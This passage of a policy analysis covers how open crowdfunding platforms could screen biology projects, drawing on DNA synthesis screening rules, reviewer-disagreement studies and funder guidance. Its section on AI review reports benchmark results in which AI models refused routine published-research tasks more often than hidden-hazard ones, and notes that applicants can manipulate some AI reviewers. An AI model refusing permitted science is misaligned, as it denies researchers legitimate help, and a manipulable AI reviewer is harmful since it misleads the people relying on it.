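| US national policy | Verified screening, if they want to sell to federally funded buyers | Issued November 2026, in full effect October 2027 |
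| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Screening by everyone who sells to US customers | Pending on 12 November 2026 |
| California bill AB 1864 | Mandatory screening | Introduced February 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | Screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Voluntary checks on orders and customers | Published October 2024 |
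| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Mandatory screening | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

A US law would also affect suppliers abroad, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their US customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases, and they think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The other half would still depend on national rules, which many countries don't have.

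### How many suppliers screen?

According to Zakaria and colleagues, IBBIS has found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. Some companies may screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened is also probably much higher than the share of suppliers that screen, because large suppliers fill more orders, and Mehta and Hopkins report that the major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent.

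An average is a poor guide to the risk from someone who is looking for the weakest supplier. Screening also varies by country. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its standards.

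Membership in the IGSC, a respected industry group, doesn't guarantee good screening. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 IGSC members, sent material they should have withheld. Other researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins exposed weaknesses in screening software, which later updates only partly fixed.

Even committed supporters of screening are unsure how well it will work. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post published the day after the new US policy, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the policy as a big step but accepted that synthesis screening might become less robust than they had hoped. They said they would give it lower priority if that happened. A platform that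 relied completely on suppliers would have no alternative ready if screening weakened.

### Projects with nothing to flag

Perfect screening by every supplier would still miss many of the projects that should worry a funder.

A supplier would have had no reason to stop the Glowing Plant team's order, because genes for making light don't cause disease. The Minnesota students' gene drive would probably have passed too, since suppliers screen for much the same kinds of hazard as the iGEM reviewers who missed it.

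Some projects, such as purely computational ones, involve no synthetic DNA. The retired teacher plans to collect her leaf mould from the allotments, and someone studying bacteria from a local pond could also collect their own samples. Gigi Gronvall made a related criticism of the new US policy, telling *Science* that researchers have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, cause a different problem because their owners no longer have to order each sequence. The US government requires federally funded buyers to choose machines that run only jobs authorised by a verified screening system, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gronvall pointed out that this applies only to new machines. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use. Monrad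 and colleagues couldn't find anyone working full-time on securing these machines.

A typical Experiment grant is probably too small to buy a synthesiser, but a grantee may work in a laboratory that already has one. A platform can find out by asking where the DNA will come from.

Suppliers also know very little about what happens after delivery. The gene in the bacterial test kit might go to an experienced technician in a locked laboratory or to a beginner working at a kitchen table. If the gene is harmless by itself, the supplier has little reason to ask. Screening is mainly a biosecurity measure, so it does little to prevent accidents.

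### How the two checks help each other

A funding platform sees a project's plan and the applicant, while a supplier sees the DNA being ordered, so each can catch things the other would miss.

For instance, the person developing the bacterial test might write only that she will "order the target gene". A platform employee would learn almost nothing from this, and the developer herself may not realise that the gene is a sequence of concern. The supplier's software has the exact sequence and can compare it with a database, which a general reviewer could not do. An order is also harder to disguise than a proposal written with a chatbot, because the supplier sees what she is trying to buy.

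Suppliers find it hardest to establish why a customer wants the material, and the platform can help with this. A university scientist can give an institutional email address and the name of a biosafety officer, but an amateur has neither, so a cautious supplier may refuse a legitimate order. If the platform has already confirmed the amateur's identity, read her plan and spoken to the manager of her community laboratory, it could tell the supplier so. This would make screening less of a burden for amateurs, who are the most likely to complain about it.

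A platform should vouch only for what it has checked. If Experiment confirmed that a campaign was real and had reached its target, a supplier might take this as evidence that somebody had reviewed the biology. The supplier would then mistake two weak checks for a thorough review. A short statement of what the platform did and didn't review would be safer than a general letter of support.

Platforms should also find out when a supplier refuses a grantee's order. The supplier does not know that a crowdfunding site funded the order, and may not want to discuss a customer with an outsider. The platform could solve both problems by using the grant agreement to require grantees to report any refusal within a few days and allow the supplier to talk to the platform. Because screening produces false alarms, the platform should discuss a refusal with the grantee before deciding on a ban. Two refusals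 for material that the original plan never mentioned would be much more worrying.

### Should a grant require suppliers that screen?

A platform should require any grantee who buys synthetic DNA or RNA with its money to use a supplier that screens orders. The platform doesn't need a biologist to apply this rule, and most grantees in rich countries could comply without changing much, because the largest suppliers already screen. The rule would also hold amateurs to roughly the same purchasing standard as federally funded scientists, and platforms could adopt it without waiting for Congress.

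After a 2022 state law on purchases of synthetic genes by California's public universities, the two university systems built an online dashboard for their buyers. It lists suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria and includes a tool for asking other suppliers to attest that they comply, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. A funding platform could likewise keep a list of compliant suppliers and use a standard attestation form for others.

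Such lists are weak because suppliers have mostly vouched for themselves. For example, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* promises to update the company's attestation as soon as possible if it stops complying. The same page describes the IGSC's guidelines as designed to comply with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since withdrawn. The company may screen very well, but a customer can't tell from a statement like this. NIST's tests should make the federal list of Adherent Suppliers much more trustworthy, so a platform could accept IGSC members and attesting suppliers for now and switch to that list once it is ready.

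A public list of suppliers that screen orders also hints at which ones don't, and one of Sentinel Bio's goals is to keep people with bad intentions from working out which suppliers might let an order through. This seems a minor objection to a platform's list, because the federal scheme has to tell buyers which suppliers qualify anyway, and a company may be missing from a list only because it never applied.

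A platform could check compliance in several ways, depending on how much effort the project deserves:

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant ticks a box | They know about the rule | They may forget it or lie |
| The budget names each supplier, and staff compare the names with a list | They plan to comply | They can change supplier after the money arrives |
| The grantee sends the order confirmation before receiving the next payment | They placed at least one order with an approved supplier | They may have placed others elsewhere |
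| The platform pays the supplier directly | The grant money went to an approved supplier | The grantee can still use other money |

Naming suppliers in the budget is probably enough for most projects. Experiment already asks for a budget, so this would add a line or two. Direct payment takes staff time and works badly when a grantee needs to reorder quickly, so it makes more sense for the few projects that a reviewer has worried about.

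The condition should cover anyone who orders material for the project, because a grantee may pay a contract laboratory that buys the DNA itself. It should also cover any use of a benchtop synthesiser. Ready-made genetic material from a collaborator is harder to deal with, because synthesis screening was not meant to cover it. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and some of these other materials, but platforms have no established list to use yet. For now, a platform could ask grantees to declare such material and have someone look at unusual cases.

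A rigid rule that DNA must come from suppliers that screen orders would be unfair to applicants in countries where few local suppliers do. A student in one of the African countries that IBBIS studied might have to import DNA, pay more and wait longer. Zakaria and colleagues warn that requiring advanced standards from the start can make suppliers in such places give up on screening, and they recommend starting with basic checks and adding to them. A platform could follow this advice by allowing exceptions when an applicant explains the difficulty and a reviewer has seen a list of what the applicant plans to order.

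Crowdfunded projects spend too little on DNA for the loss of their business to make a supplier start screening. Zakaria and colleagues value the DNA synthesis market at $5.95 billion in 2026. Experiment has raised about $12 million since 2012, so even if its grantees had spent every dollar on DNA, the total would equal about 0.2% of one year's sales.

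## Can reviewers or AI models tell risky proposals from safe ones?

Reviewers and AI models can only roughly tell risky proposals from safe ones. Experienced reviewers disagree widely about borderline projects, and AI models flag a lot of harmless biology while missing some hazards. Risky proposals are also so rare that even a fairly accurate screen would produce mostly false alarms. Reviewers and AI models can still help a platform decide which proposals deserve a closer look, but a flag is weak grounds for rejecting one.

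### Experts and students rate the same projects

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from an experiment with past iGEM projects. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 experts who had reviewed iGEM projects or assessed dual-use research, and 49 students who had recently competed in iGEM. In 2021, each person rated up to four projects. All four had raised some concern, but US policy would not have required a formal dual-use review of any of them.

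For each project, participants read four to eight pages based on the team's own safety form. They answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for universities about possible harms and benefits, and then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. They also said which of eight measures they would recommend, ranging from more training to stopping the project.

On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on only about 60% of the measures, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They agreed more often (81%) about modifying or stopping a project, but that was because few experts recommended either. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%.

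The experts' risk ratings varied at least as much as the students'. Experience seemed to affect how worried people were more than how much they agreed with one another. Experts gave an average rating of 2.3 and students 2.9, and students recommended more precautions. The two groups differed most on a project involving psilocybin, an illegal drug, which students rated 3.5 and experts 1.8. Greene and colleagues suspect that the groups disagreed about whether making illicit drugs counts as a dual-use problem. If so, a sentence in the instructions clarifying this might have removed much of the gap.

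The standard questions didn't help much. Students rated each project before and after answering them, and their average ratings barely changed. The experts gave only one rating, so we can't tell whether the questions changed their minds. But a platform shouldn't assume that a longer form will produce better judgements. It may be more useful for getting facts from the applicant.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much real committees disagree. Participants worked alone and couldn't ask the teams anything, and several complained that they had too little information. Greene and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline projects, and the same experts might have agreed immediately that the retired teacher's tomato project was safe. The study also had only 8 to 11 experts per project, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between experts and students.

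A smaller exercise found similar disagreement. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) had three scientists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, decide whether 22 virus papers described dangerous gain-of-function research. They disagreed on seven. Two of the scientists saw the most experienced one's assessment before giving their own, so independent reviewers might have disagreed more often. The scientists also judged finished papers, whereas a funder has to predict the results from a plan.

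Reviewers in other fields do no better. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research on AI and science, agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript averaged 0.17 across 48 studies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one trial at a medical journal, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript.

### Who happens to be on the committee

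If experts disagree this much, a project's fate may depend on who reviews it. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project called "Insect vectors" would have stopped it. Suppose that a quarter of all experts share their view, and that a university picks five reviewers at random, the minimum for an institutional review entity. Each reviewer has a 1 − 2/8 = 75% chance of not wanting to stop the project, so the chance that none of the five would is:

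(1 − 2/8)^5 = 0.75^5 = 23.7%

One of eight experts would have stopped the psilocybin project, so at that rate a five-person committee would have a 51.3% chance, or (1 − 1/8)^5, of starting without anyone who wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues add that people who already agree tend to become more certain as they talk, which would fit the reports that committees approve nearly everything.

The same sum shows how little a small platform can expect from one or two reviewers.

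| Share of experts who would stop the project | No objector with one reviewer | No objector with two | No objector with five | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance of an objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 75% | 56% | 23.7% | 11 |
| 1 of 8 | 87.5% | 77% | 51.3% | 23 |

These percentages are rough estimates, because one or two people out of eight is a very rough guide to what experts in general think. The objectors may also have been wrong, since nobody knows whether either project should have been stopped. The calculation therefore shows only how often no committee member would raise the objection.

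No platform will hire 23 reviewers for a $3,000 project. A cheaper option is to let any one reader send a proposal for closer review. If a quarter of experts would share a concern, a single reader would raise it 25% of the time, and at least one of two readers would raise it 44% of the time. If both readers had to agree, the concern would lead to closer review about 6% of the time.

### Screening biology papers with AI

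Software can screen far more papers than any committee. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, collected 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post work before peer review. They first searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which left 2,361 papers (4.5%). An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 newest of these, fewer than 2% of the papers collected.

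The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered types of DURC, three covered research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered technical details that might help someone misuse the work. Sharma and colleagues ran the model three times on each paper and flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. Of these, 114 met the threshold for DURC, 142 for pandemic pathogens and 53 for technical detail, with some meeting it in more than one category. If the other filtered papers were similar, the method would flag about 1% of the whole collection.

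Sharma and colleagues did not check these flags against expert judgement on a large scale. They did test the method on 500 biology papers that the word search had excluded and 500 papers from arXiv, a site mostly for other sciences. Both sets scored close to zero, so the model can recognise papers that have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. A funder needs to separate worrying pathogen studies from routine ones, which is much harder.

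The scores also depended heavily on the model. The filtered papers averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, so a threshold of 3 is much harder to reach with gpt-oss-120b. When Sharma and colleagues compared three runs of GPT-4.1, the scores didn't agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

Even consistent flags wouldn't measure how dangerous a paper is. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a vaccine study might score highly. The model received only a title and an abstract, with no information about the laboratory's precautions or how hard the work would be to repeat. Sharma and colleagues say they don't consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent.

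One problem with the word search is that its results depend on the choice of words. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tried three word lists on a collection of coronavirus papers. The narrowest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%.

An alarming term can also be a poor guide to risk. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and nearly three-quarters were about human genetics and didn't mention a microbe. Only 145, or 0.7%, looked like dangerous gain-of-function research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. The search also missed relevant work. The researchers knew of 62 experiments that moved disease-related genes between microbes and thought most of them met the definition, but only 12 of the papers used the term.

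A funding platform would have similar trouble. The tomato proposal mentions disease, mould and resistance, so a broad word list would probably flag it. A list of dangerous pathogens would have missed the Minnesota students' gene drive.

### Asking AI to judge a request

Other tests from 2026 use requests for help, which resemble funding proposals more closely than abstracts do. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and the software that runs it on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, apparently because the safeguards responded more to a request's wording than to its biology.

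Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task should be accepted, which is closer to reviewing than refusing to help is. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when asked to do the work. The improvement is small, and the sample was also small because the AI companies' filters blocked many requests before the models could consider them.

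These results may be too pessimistic for a funding platform. Wintermute and colleagues designed the hazards to be hard to spot, while a careless but honest applicant has no reason to hide anything. Stronger models have also come out since the study appeared in July. But an AI company's filters could block a platform's request to review a virology proposal. Staff should then record the proposal as unreviewed and not treat the block as a warning about the applicant.

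*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science. Its test sorts 542 prompts into three levels of risk. A platform could also use three levels, which would give it the useful option of asking the applicant one question, in addition to accepting or refusing.

AI reviewers seem better at finding technical problems than at judging context. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial where AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught errors in methods, code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Dual-use risk depends a lot on context, such as where the applicant will do the work and what other people could do with the results. An AI model may well flag that an organism needs a permit but miss that the applicant plans to grow it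 in a spare room.

Using several models may not solve this. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, three leading models agreed well with one another about the quality of research abstracts but only moderately with human experts, and they were much less reliable on subjective criteria. Chang and Zhang (2026) give a mathematical reason to distrust such agreement in *Multi-Agent Screening*. If several models represent a proposal in the same way, they can share a mistake that adding more models won't remove. No one can tell from the models' answers alone whether a unanimous verdict is right.

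### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 biology proposals, 2 of which are risky, and its screen catches 90% of risky proposals and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. That is probably better than any of the AI systems above would do.

- Of the 2 risky proposals, it flags 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 on average.
- Of the 998 harmless ones, it flags 998 × 0.05 = 49.9.
- It therefore raises about 52 flags, of which 1.8 ÷ 51.7 = 3.5% are right.

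If a screen is right about 95% of all proposals, and harmless proposals outnumber risky ones by 499 to 1, more than 96% of the people it flags will have done nothing worrying. Even a small error rate among so many harmless proposals produces far more false flags than correct ones.

A second review helps a lot. Suppose an expert reviews the 52 flagged proposals, keeps the flag on 90% of the risky ones, and removes it from 90% of the harmless ones.

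| Stage | Risky proposals remaining | Harmless proposals remaining | Share that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| After the first screen | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| After the second review | 1.6 | 5.0 | about 25% |

After the second review, about one in four of the remaining proposals is of real concern, which is enough to justify a serious conversation with each applicant. But the second review misses some risky proposals that the first caught, so the two stages together catch 81%, compared with 90% for the first alone. These estimates assume that the expert makes different mistakes from the screen, but an expert who relies on the AI's summary may repeat its errors.

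The figure of 2 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for crowdfunded biology. If 10 proposals in 1,000 were of concern, only about 15% of the first screen's flags would be right. If the rate stayed at 2 in 1,000 but the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would be nearly the same.

Developers' tests of their own tools may understate false alarms. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool for screening genetic engineering plans that refused none of 288 legitimate ones, but 280 of those plans differed only in the name of the gene. Proposals on a real platform would be much more varied, and the tool might wrongly refuse one because of an unusual phrase or organism that the test didn't include.

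### What this means for triage

A first check should determine only how much scrutiny a proposal gets. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends this to funders, with rapid screening for every proposal and detailed assessment for the few that need it. In the example above, a platform that rejected everything its first check flagged would turn away about 28 harmless projects for each risky one. Platforms should also keep flags private, because a public label of "dual-use concern" would unfairly harm most of the people who received it and point others to the few hazardous projects.

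In its early years, Experiment ran about 110 biology campaigns a year. At that scale, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean five or six false alarms a year, which would be manageable. A proposal of real concern would arrive perhaps once every four or five years. I worry more about boredom than workload, because someone who has cleared 25 harmless flags in a row may not look very hard at the next one.

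A platform of that size doesn't need AI to save time, either. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* estimates that a human reviewer spends three minutes on an abstract. Even at 20 minutes per project page, reviewing 110 proposals a year would take less than 40 hours. AI would be more useful for answering questions the staff can't, such as whether an organism is regulated or what an unfamiliar technique does. A person should still look at the proposals it clears, partly because applicants can manipulate some AI reviewers. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a biomedical funder, decided to use AI routinely for a first look at proposals, according to *AI assisted pre screening of biomedical research proposals*. But its system judges quality, and the same approach may not work for safety problems, which are much rarer.

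For the second review, Greene and colleagues suggest that each reviewer form a view privately and that everyone share their first thoughts before the discussion starts. This makes it harder for a confident or senior member to decide the outcome early. They also want reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how, because an applicant can answer or fix a specific concern like "spores could leave the room on your shoes" but can't respond to "high risk".

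Reviewers may not need to agree on a project's risk if a precaution is cheap. In the iGEM experiment, people disagreed sharply about the psilocybin project's risk, but they recommended better biosecurity in more than 80% of their assessments, presumably to stop someone stealing the drug. A platform can ask for the drug to be kept in a locked cupboard before reviewers agree on whether to rate the project's risk a 2 or a 4.

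Finding what the first check misses is harder. Chang and Zhang recommend having someone assess a random sample of the items the system cleared. That works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If one risky proposal was among the 948 the screen cleared, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Even if all 100 looked harmless, up to about 3% of the cleared proposals could still be risky.

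The platform would learn more by planting test cases among the real proposals, much as the medical journal did with its manuscript. It should use past cases that are already public, to avoid inventing new hazards, and change the details in case an AI model recognises them. The Minnesota gene drive, which iGEM's reviewers missed, would be a good first test.

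## How would a screen for an open platform work?

An open platform could screen biology projects twice, checking for hazardous information before a page goes public and for safety before paying out money. Most proposals would need only a few minutes of staff time. Funders of infectious disease research have guidance on reviewing proposals, but it is written for confidential applications from people backed by an institution. A platform would have to adapt it.

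### The Bio Funders Compact

In June 2024, NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, launched a public pledge for funders. Under NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, signatories make five commitments:

- review the biosafety and biosecurity of proposals before funding them
- check afterwards whether the researchers follow good practice
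- write a plan for fulfilling the pledge
- put a particular person or team in charge
- share good practice with other funders

NTI justifies the pledge by stating that "most funders do not conduct rigorous biosecurity reviews". The same page later changes "most" to "many" and cites no survey, so the claim is better read as an informed impression than a measurement. It is consistent with the open platforms' own rules.

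The pledge began with CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, and those three still seem to be its only signatories. NTI listed no others in August 2026. CEPI and Sentinel Bio already worked on epidemics or biosecurity, so they probably needed little persuading.

The pledge leaves the details to each signatory, but NTI suggests useful terms for grant agreements. The agreements could require grantees to report accidents, near misses and risky changes of plan, and allow the funder to suspend payment after a serious violation. A platform with a handful of staff could manage this, but it probably couldn't inspect laboratories, which NTI suggests as one way to check on grantees.

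### NTI's guidance for funders

About eighteen months after the launch, NTI published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which divides a funder's review into three steps.

The first is rapid screening. The funder asks whether the project is entirely in silico and, if it isn't, whether it involves any of the following:

- pathogens known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
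- changes to a biological agent that could enable it to cause large-scale harm
- agents whose ability to spread widely or seriously harm people is unknown

If the answer to all three is no, this review ends and the proposal moves on to the funder's ordinary checks. NTI's *How Funders Can Make Life Science Research Safer and Faster* says that the screening takes "minutes, not weeks" and that users don't need to be biosecurity experts. That is believable when a proposal names a well-known pathogen, but less so when someone has to predict what a change to an organism might do, since even experts disagree about that.

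Any yes leads to a detailed assessment of how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The funder looks at the planned procedures, the laboratory, the experience of its safety staff and the institution's record. Research that could cause widespread harm to people should go ahead only if it meets four core requirements:

- The researchers will work safely, securely and responsibly.
- They have taken measures to minimise the remaining risk.
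- The work should bring substantial public health benefits soon, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly around the world.
- No safer research could achieve the same public health goal.

Hardly any $3,000 project could offer a near-term benefit to global public health, so on an open platform these requirements rule out nearly all projects that could cause widespread harm. That seems right, because such work should be funded by an organization that can visit the laboratory.

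In the last step, mitigation, the funder confirms that the laboratory meets recognised standards and that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the plan. It also checks that the researchers have a biosecurity plan, a way to handle sensitive results before publication, and a procedure for pausing work and telling the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. Where safety arrangements are weak, NTI suggests that funders consider helping to improve them before deciding to decline the project.

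### What the guidance leaves out

NTI's guidance doesn't say how to review purely computational (in silico) projects, and it excludes AI-enabled design work that could lead to physical organisms or genetic material. In June 2026, NTI described its guidance on in silico work as "under development" and its framework for AI-enabled design as "forthcoming". Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The omission is awkward because NTI's examples of how to fulfil the Compact include reviewing in silico proposals.

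CEPI has partly filled this gap for its own grants. Applicants who are developing AI tools for biology complete a form, *AI tool risk identification* (2026), in which they rate how much the tool could help a trained scientist cause harm, how far it would lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how independently it operates. They must also justify any plan to make the tool fully public. CEPI can then ask for more information, reject the tool, refer it for further review, approve it with extra oversight, or accept it as it is. The obvious weakness is that applicants rate their own work, but CEPI may require an outside expert to evaluate a tool if the risk is high or uncertain.

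NTI also concentrates on large-scale harm to people, so a gene drive in yeast or an experiment on a crop disease could pass the rapid screening with a "no" to every question. UKRI covers a wider range of research, and its examples of work that may carry a misuse risk include gene drives, plant pathogens and the isolation of unknown microbes from wild animals.

The most serious problem for a platform is that projects that pass the screen get no further review. NTI's guidance leaves out ordinary laboratory safety and tells funders to put these projects through the usual biosafety and ethics checks, which a university has but an open platform doesn't. Someone who spills a culture in a garage would probably have passed NTI's screening and had no other review.

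### Checking the page before it goes public

NTI recommends reviewing only shortlisted proposals, after other experts have judged their scientific merit. This saves effort and does no harm when applications are confidential. But an open platform publishes proposals before funders decide whether to support them, so thousands of people may have read a proposal by the time it reaches the equivalent of a shortlist.

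The screen proposed here adapts NTI's steps to that situation. It is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it.

1. The applicant submits a private draft of the page and a one-page form.
2. A staff member reads both, clears most projects, and decides which details can go public. If the information itself might be hazardous, an expert sees the draft before launch.
3. The page opens and people pledge money, which the platform holds.
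4. If the project reaches its target, the platform confirms who will do the work and where. Experts review the safety of the few projects that need it.
5. The platform pays, in stages for riskier projects, and looks again if the plan changes.

If the platform waits until after the campaign to review a project's safety, it doesn't have to review projects that miss their funding targets. To limit the pressure to approve a project with eager backers, the platform should tell applicants before launch what they will have to show, and tell donors that they will get refunds if the project fails review.

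The form should ask for facts and avoid the term "dual-use", which many applicants won't know.

| Question for the applicant | Answer that needs a closer look |
|---|---|
| What organisms, genetic material or toxins will you use, and where will you get them? | Anything outside a pre-approved list like iGEM's, including unknown microbes from wild animals |
| Will you change what an organism can do? | Any change that could help it spread, survive outdoors or cause harm, including a gene drive |
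| Will anything living leave the laboratory? | Yes, even as a reward for backers |
| Will you share software, data or instructions for designing or making biological material? | Yes, if they involve viruses, other pathogens or toxins |
| Where will you work, and who is responsible for safety? | At home with unlisted material, or with nobody responsible except the applicant |
| Has anyone refused, paused or put conditions on this work? | Yes |

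The question about changing organisms would have caught the Minnesota gene drive if the students had answered it honestly, and the one about living material leaving the laboratory would have caught Glowing Plant's seeds.

### Keeping hazardous details private

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) describes how RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, decides what to publish from its own research. Researchers complete a form alongside each proposal, typically in under 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to reveal a new information hazard, create another example of a known one, or make an existing one worse. If they answer no, they can skip the other questions about the hazard. If they answer yes or maybe, they describe the possible harm, who might exploit the information, and how to reduce the risk.

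A platform should copy the quick exit but not the essay about misuse. Amateurs would often get the essay wrong, and a good one would itself be a hazardous document in the platform's inbox. Staff could instead ask whether donors need each technical detail to decide whether to give. Donors need to know the purpose, the budget, who will do the work and where, but they rarely need an exact genetic sequence or a complete method. If a detail they don't need involves anything the form flagged, it should go in an attachment that only reviewers can open.

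The attachment should be available to every applicant, including those whose projects aren't dangerous. An ecologist might use it for the location of a rare orchid, and a student for an idea she doesn't want a rival to steal. If only worrying projects had one, readers could use it to identify them.

Because the public can't check a private attachment for dangers, a reviewer needs to read it in full whenever the details are sensitive.

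Applicants can also reveal too much after a project launches, when they answer a donor's question or post a progress update. Staff could ask applicants with flagged projects to share updates with them before posting them. RAND's researchers repeat their assessment when a project ends and before they publish, and one possible outcome is to publish the results without the methods. A platform could include the same option in its grant agreement.

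A screen doesn't stop an applicant from posting the full plan on a personal website. The platform controls only its own page and money, but it can at least avoid advertising the hazard to thousands of people.

### Who is applying, and where will they work?

Identity checks are hardest for the people open platforms exist to serve. *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), slides NTI prepared for a workshop at the US National Academies, lists better ways to establish the legitimacy of "otherwise unknown users" among the field's key needs.

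*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks that become stricter as the risk rises. The checks were written for people who want to use AI tools in biology, but they would suit grant applicants too. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check. At the next level, the provider would confirm an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Riskier tools would require a call or government identification, plus some evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community. For the riskiest tools, the provider would also verify the project, perhaps by contacting someone else who knows the plans.

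For a harmless project, a funding platform could rely on the identity checks it already makes for payment. If it sets safety conditions, it could add a video call, and if experts are involved, it could contact an independent person. On the call, a simple question such as "What would you do if a dish broke?" may be enough to show whether the applicant understands the plan.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the evidence. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. A platform should therefore accept a reasonable explanation in place of a university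 address, and keep identity documents separate from the proposal.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions, and others may trust a funding platform's approval more than they should. Carter and Butchello count grant documents as evidence that a project is legitimate, so if a platform pays a stranger after a careless check, the stranger could use the grant to gain access to a restricted tool elsewhere.

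The platform also needs the address of the laboratory and the name of a person responsible for safety. Applicants who use only pre-approved materials can name themselves and can work at home where the list allows it. Other applicants should name someone who knows the laboratory and can stop the work, such as a supervisor or the manager of a community laboratory. CEPI (2026) similarly asks its grantees' biosecurity managers to sign a form and promise to report changes that affect safety.

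An unaffiliated applicant may not know anyone suitable to review their project. UKRI can make funding depend on a review by a local safety committee "or another appropriate body", and a platform with a similar rule could find that body for the applicant.

### Payments, changes and appeals

Paying in stages gives the platform some influence after the project starts. Two payments are probably enough for a small grant. The first could cover training, laboratory fees and permits, and the second biological materials, once the responsible person confirms that everything is ready. A condition on DNA suppliers would also apply at that stage. A harmless project should get all its money at once, since splitting $3,000 into instalments would annoy people for no benefit.

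The second payment is a natural time for the platform to ask whether anything has changed. RAND's researchers complete a longer assessment within eight weeks of starting a project, and no later than its midpoint, because some hazards are hard to see until the work is under way. Grantees who want to change the organism, laboratory, responsible person or goal should ask first, without waiting for the payment date, and the platform should answer within a few days. If an unexpected result could make the work more dangerous, the work should pause immediately.

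NTI's guidance has no appeals process, but a platform needs one because most people its first check flags will have done nothing wrong. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. The applicant should get a specific reason, such as "you haven't said how you will dispose of the cultures", and a chance to fix the problem. If a full explanation would reveal a hazard, the platform could give a general reason and have a second expert check that the detailed one is sound.

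### What if a proposal is alarming?

Very rarely, a proposal may suggest that its author wants to hurt people. NTI's guidance doesn't cover this, and a staff member who has never seen such a proposal could easily make things worse by forwarding it to the whole office.

The staff member should stop the listing, keep the text where it is and call one colleague chosen in advance. Neither should ask the applicant for more technical detail. The colleague then shows the proposal to a trusted expert, who may well explain that it is clumsy but harmless.

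If the expert finds real danger but no sign of bad intent, the platform should decline the project privately and suggest where the applicant could get advice. If there are signs of bad intent, such as a threat or a false identity combined with a dangerous plan, the platform should preserve the records and contact the authorities, so it needs to know in advance whom to call. Reporting every strange proposal would scare off honest amateurs and give the police many false alarms.

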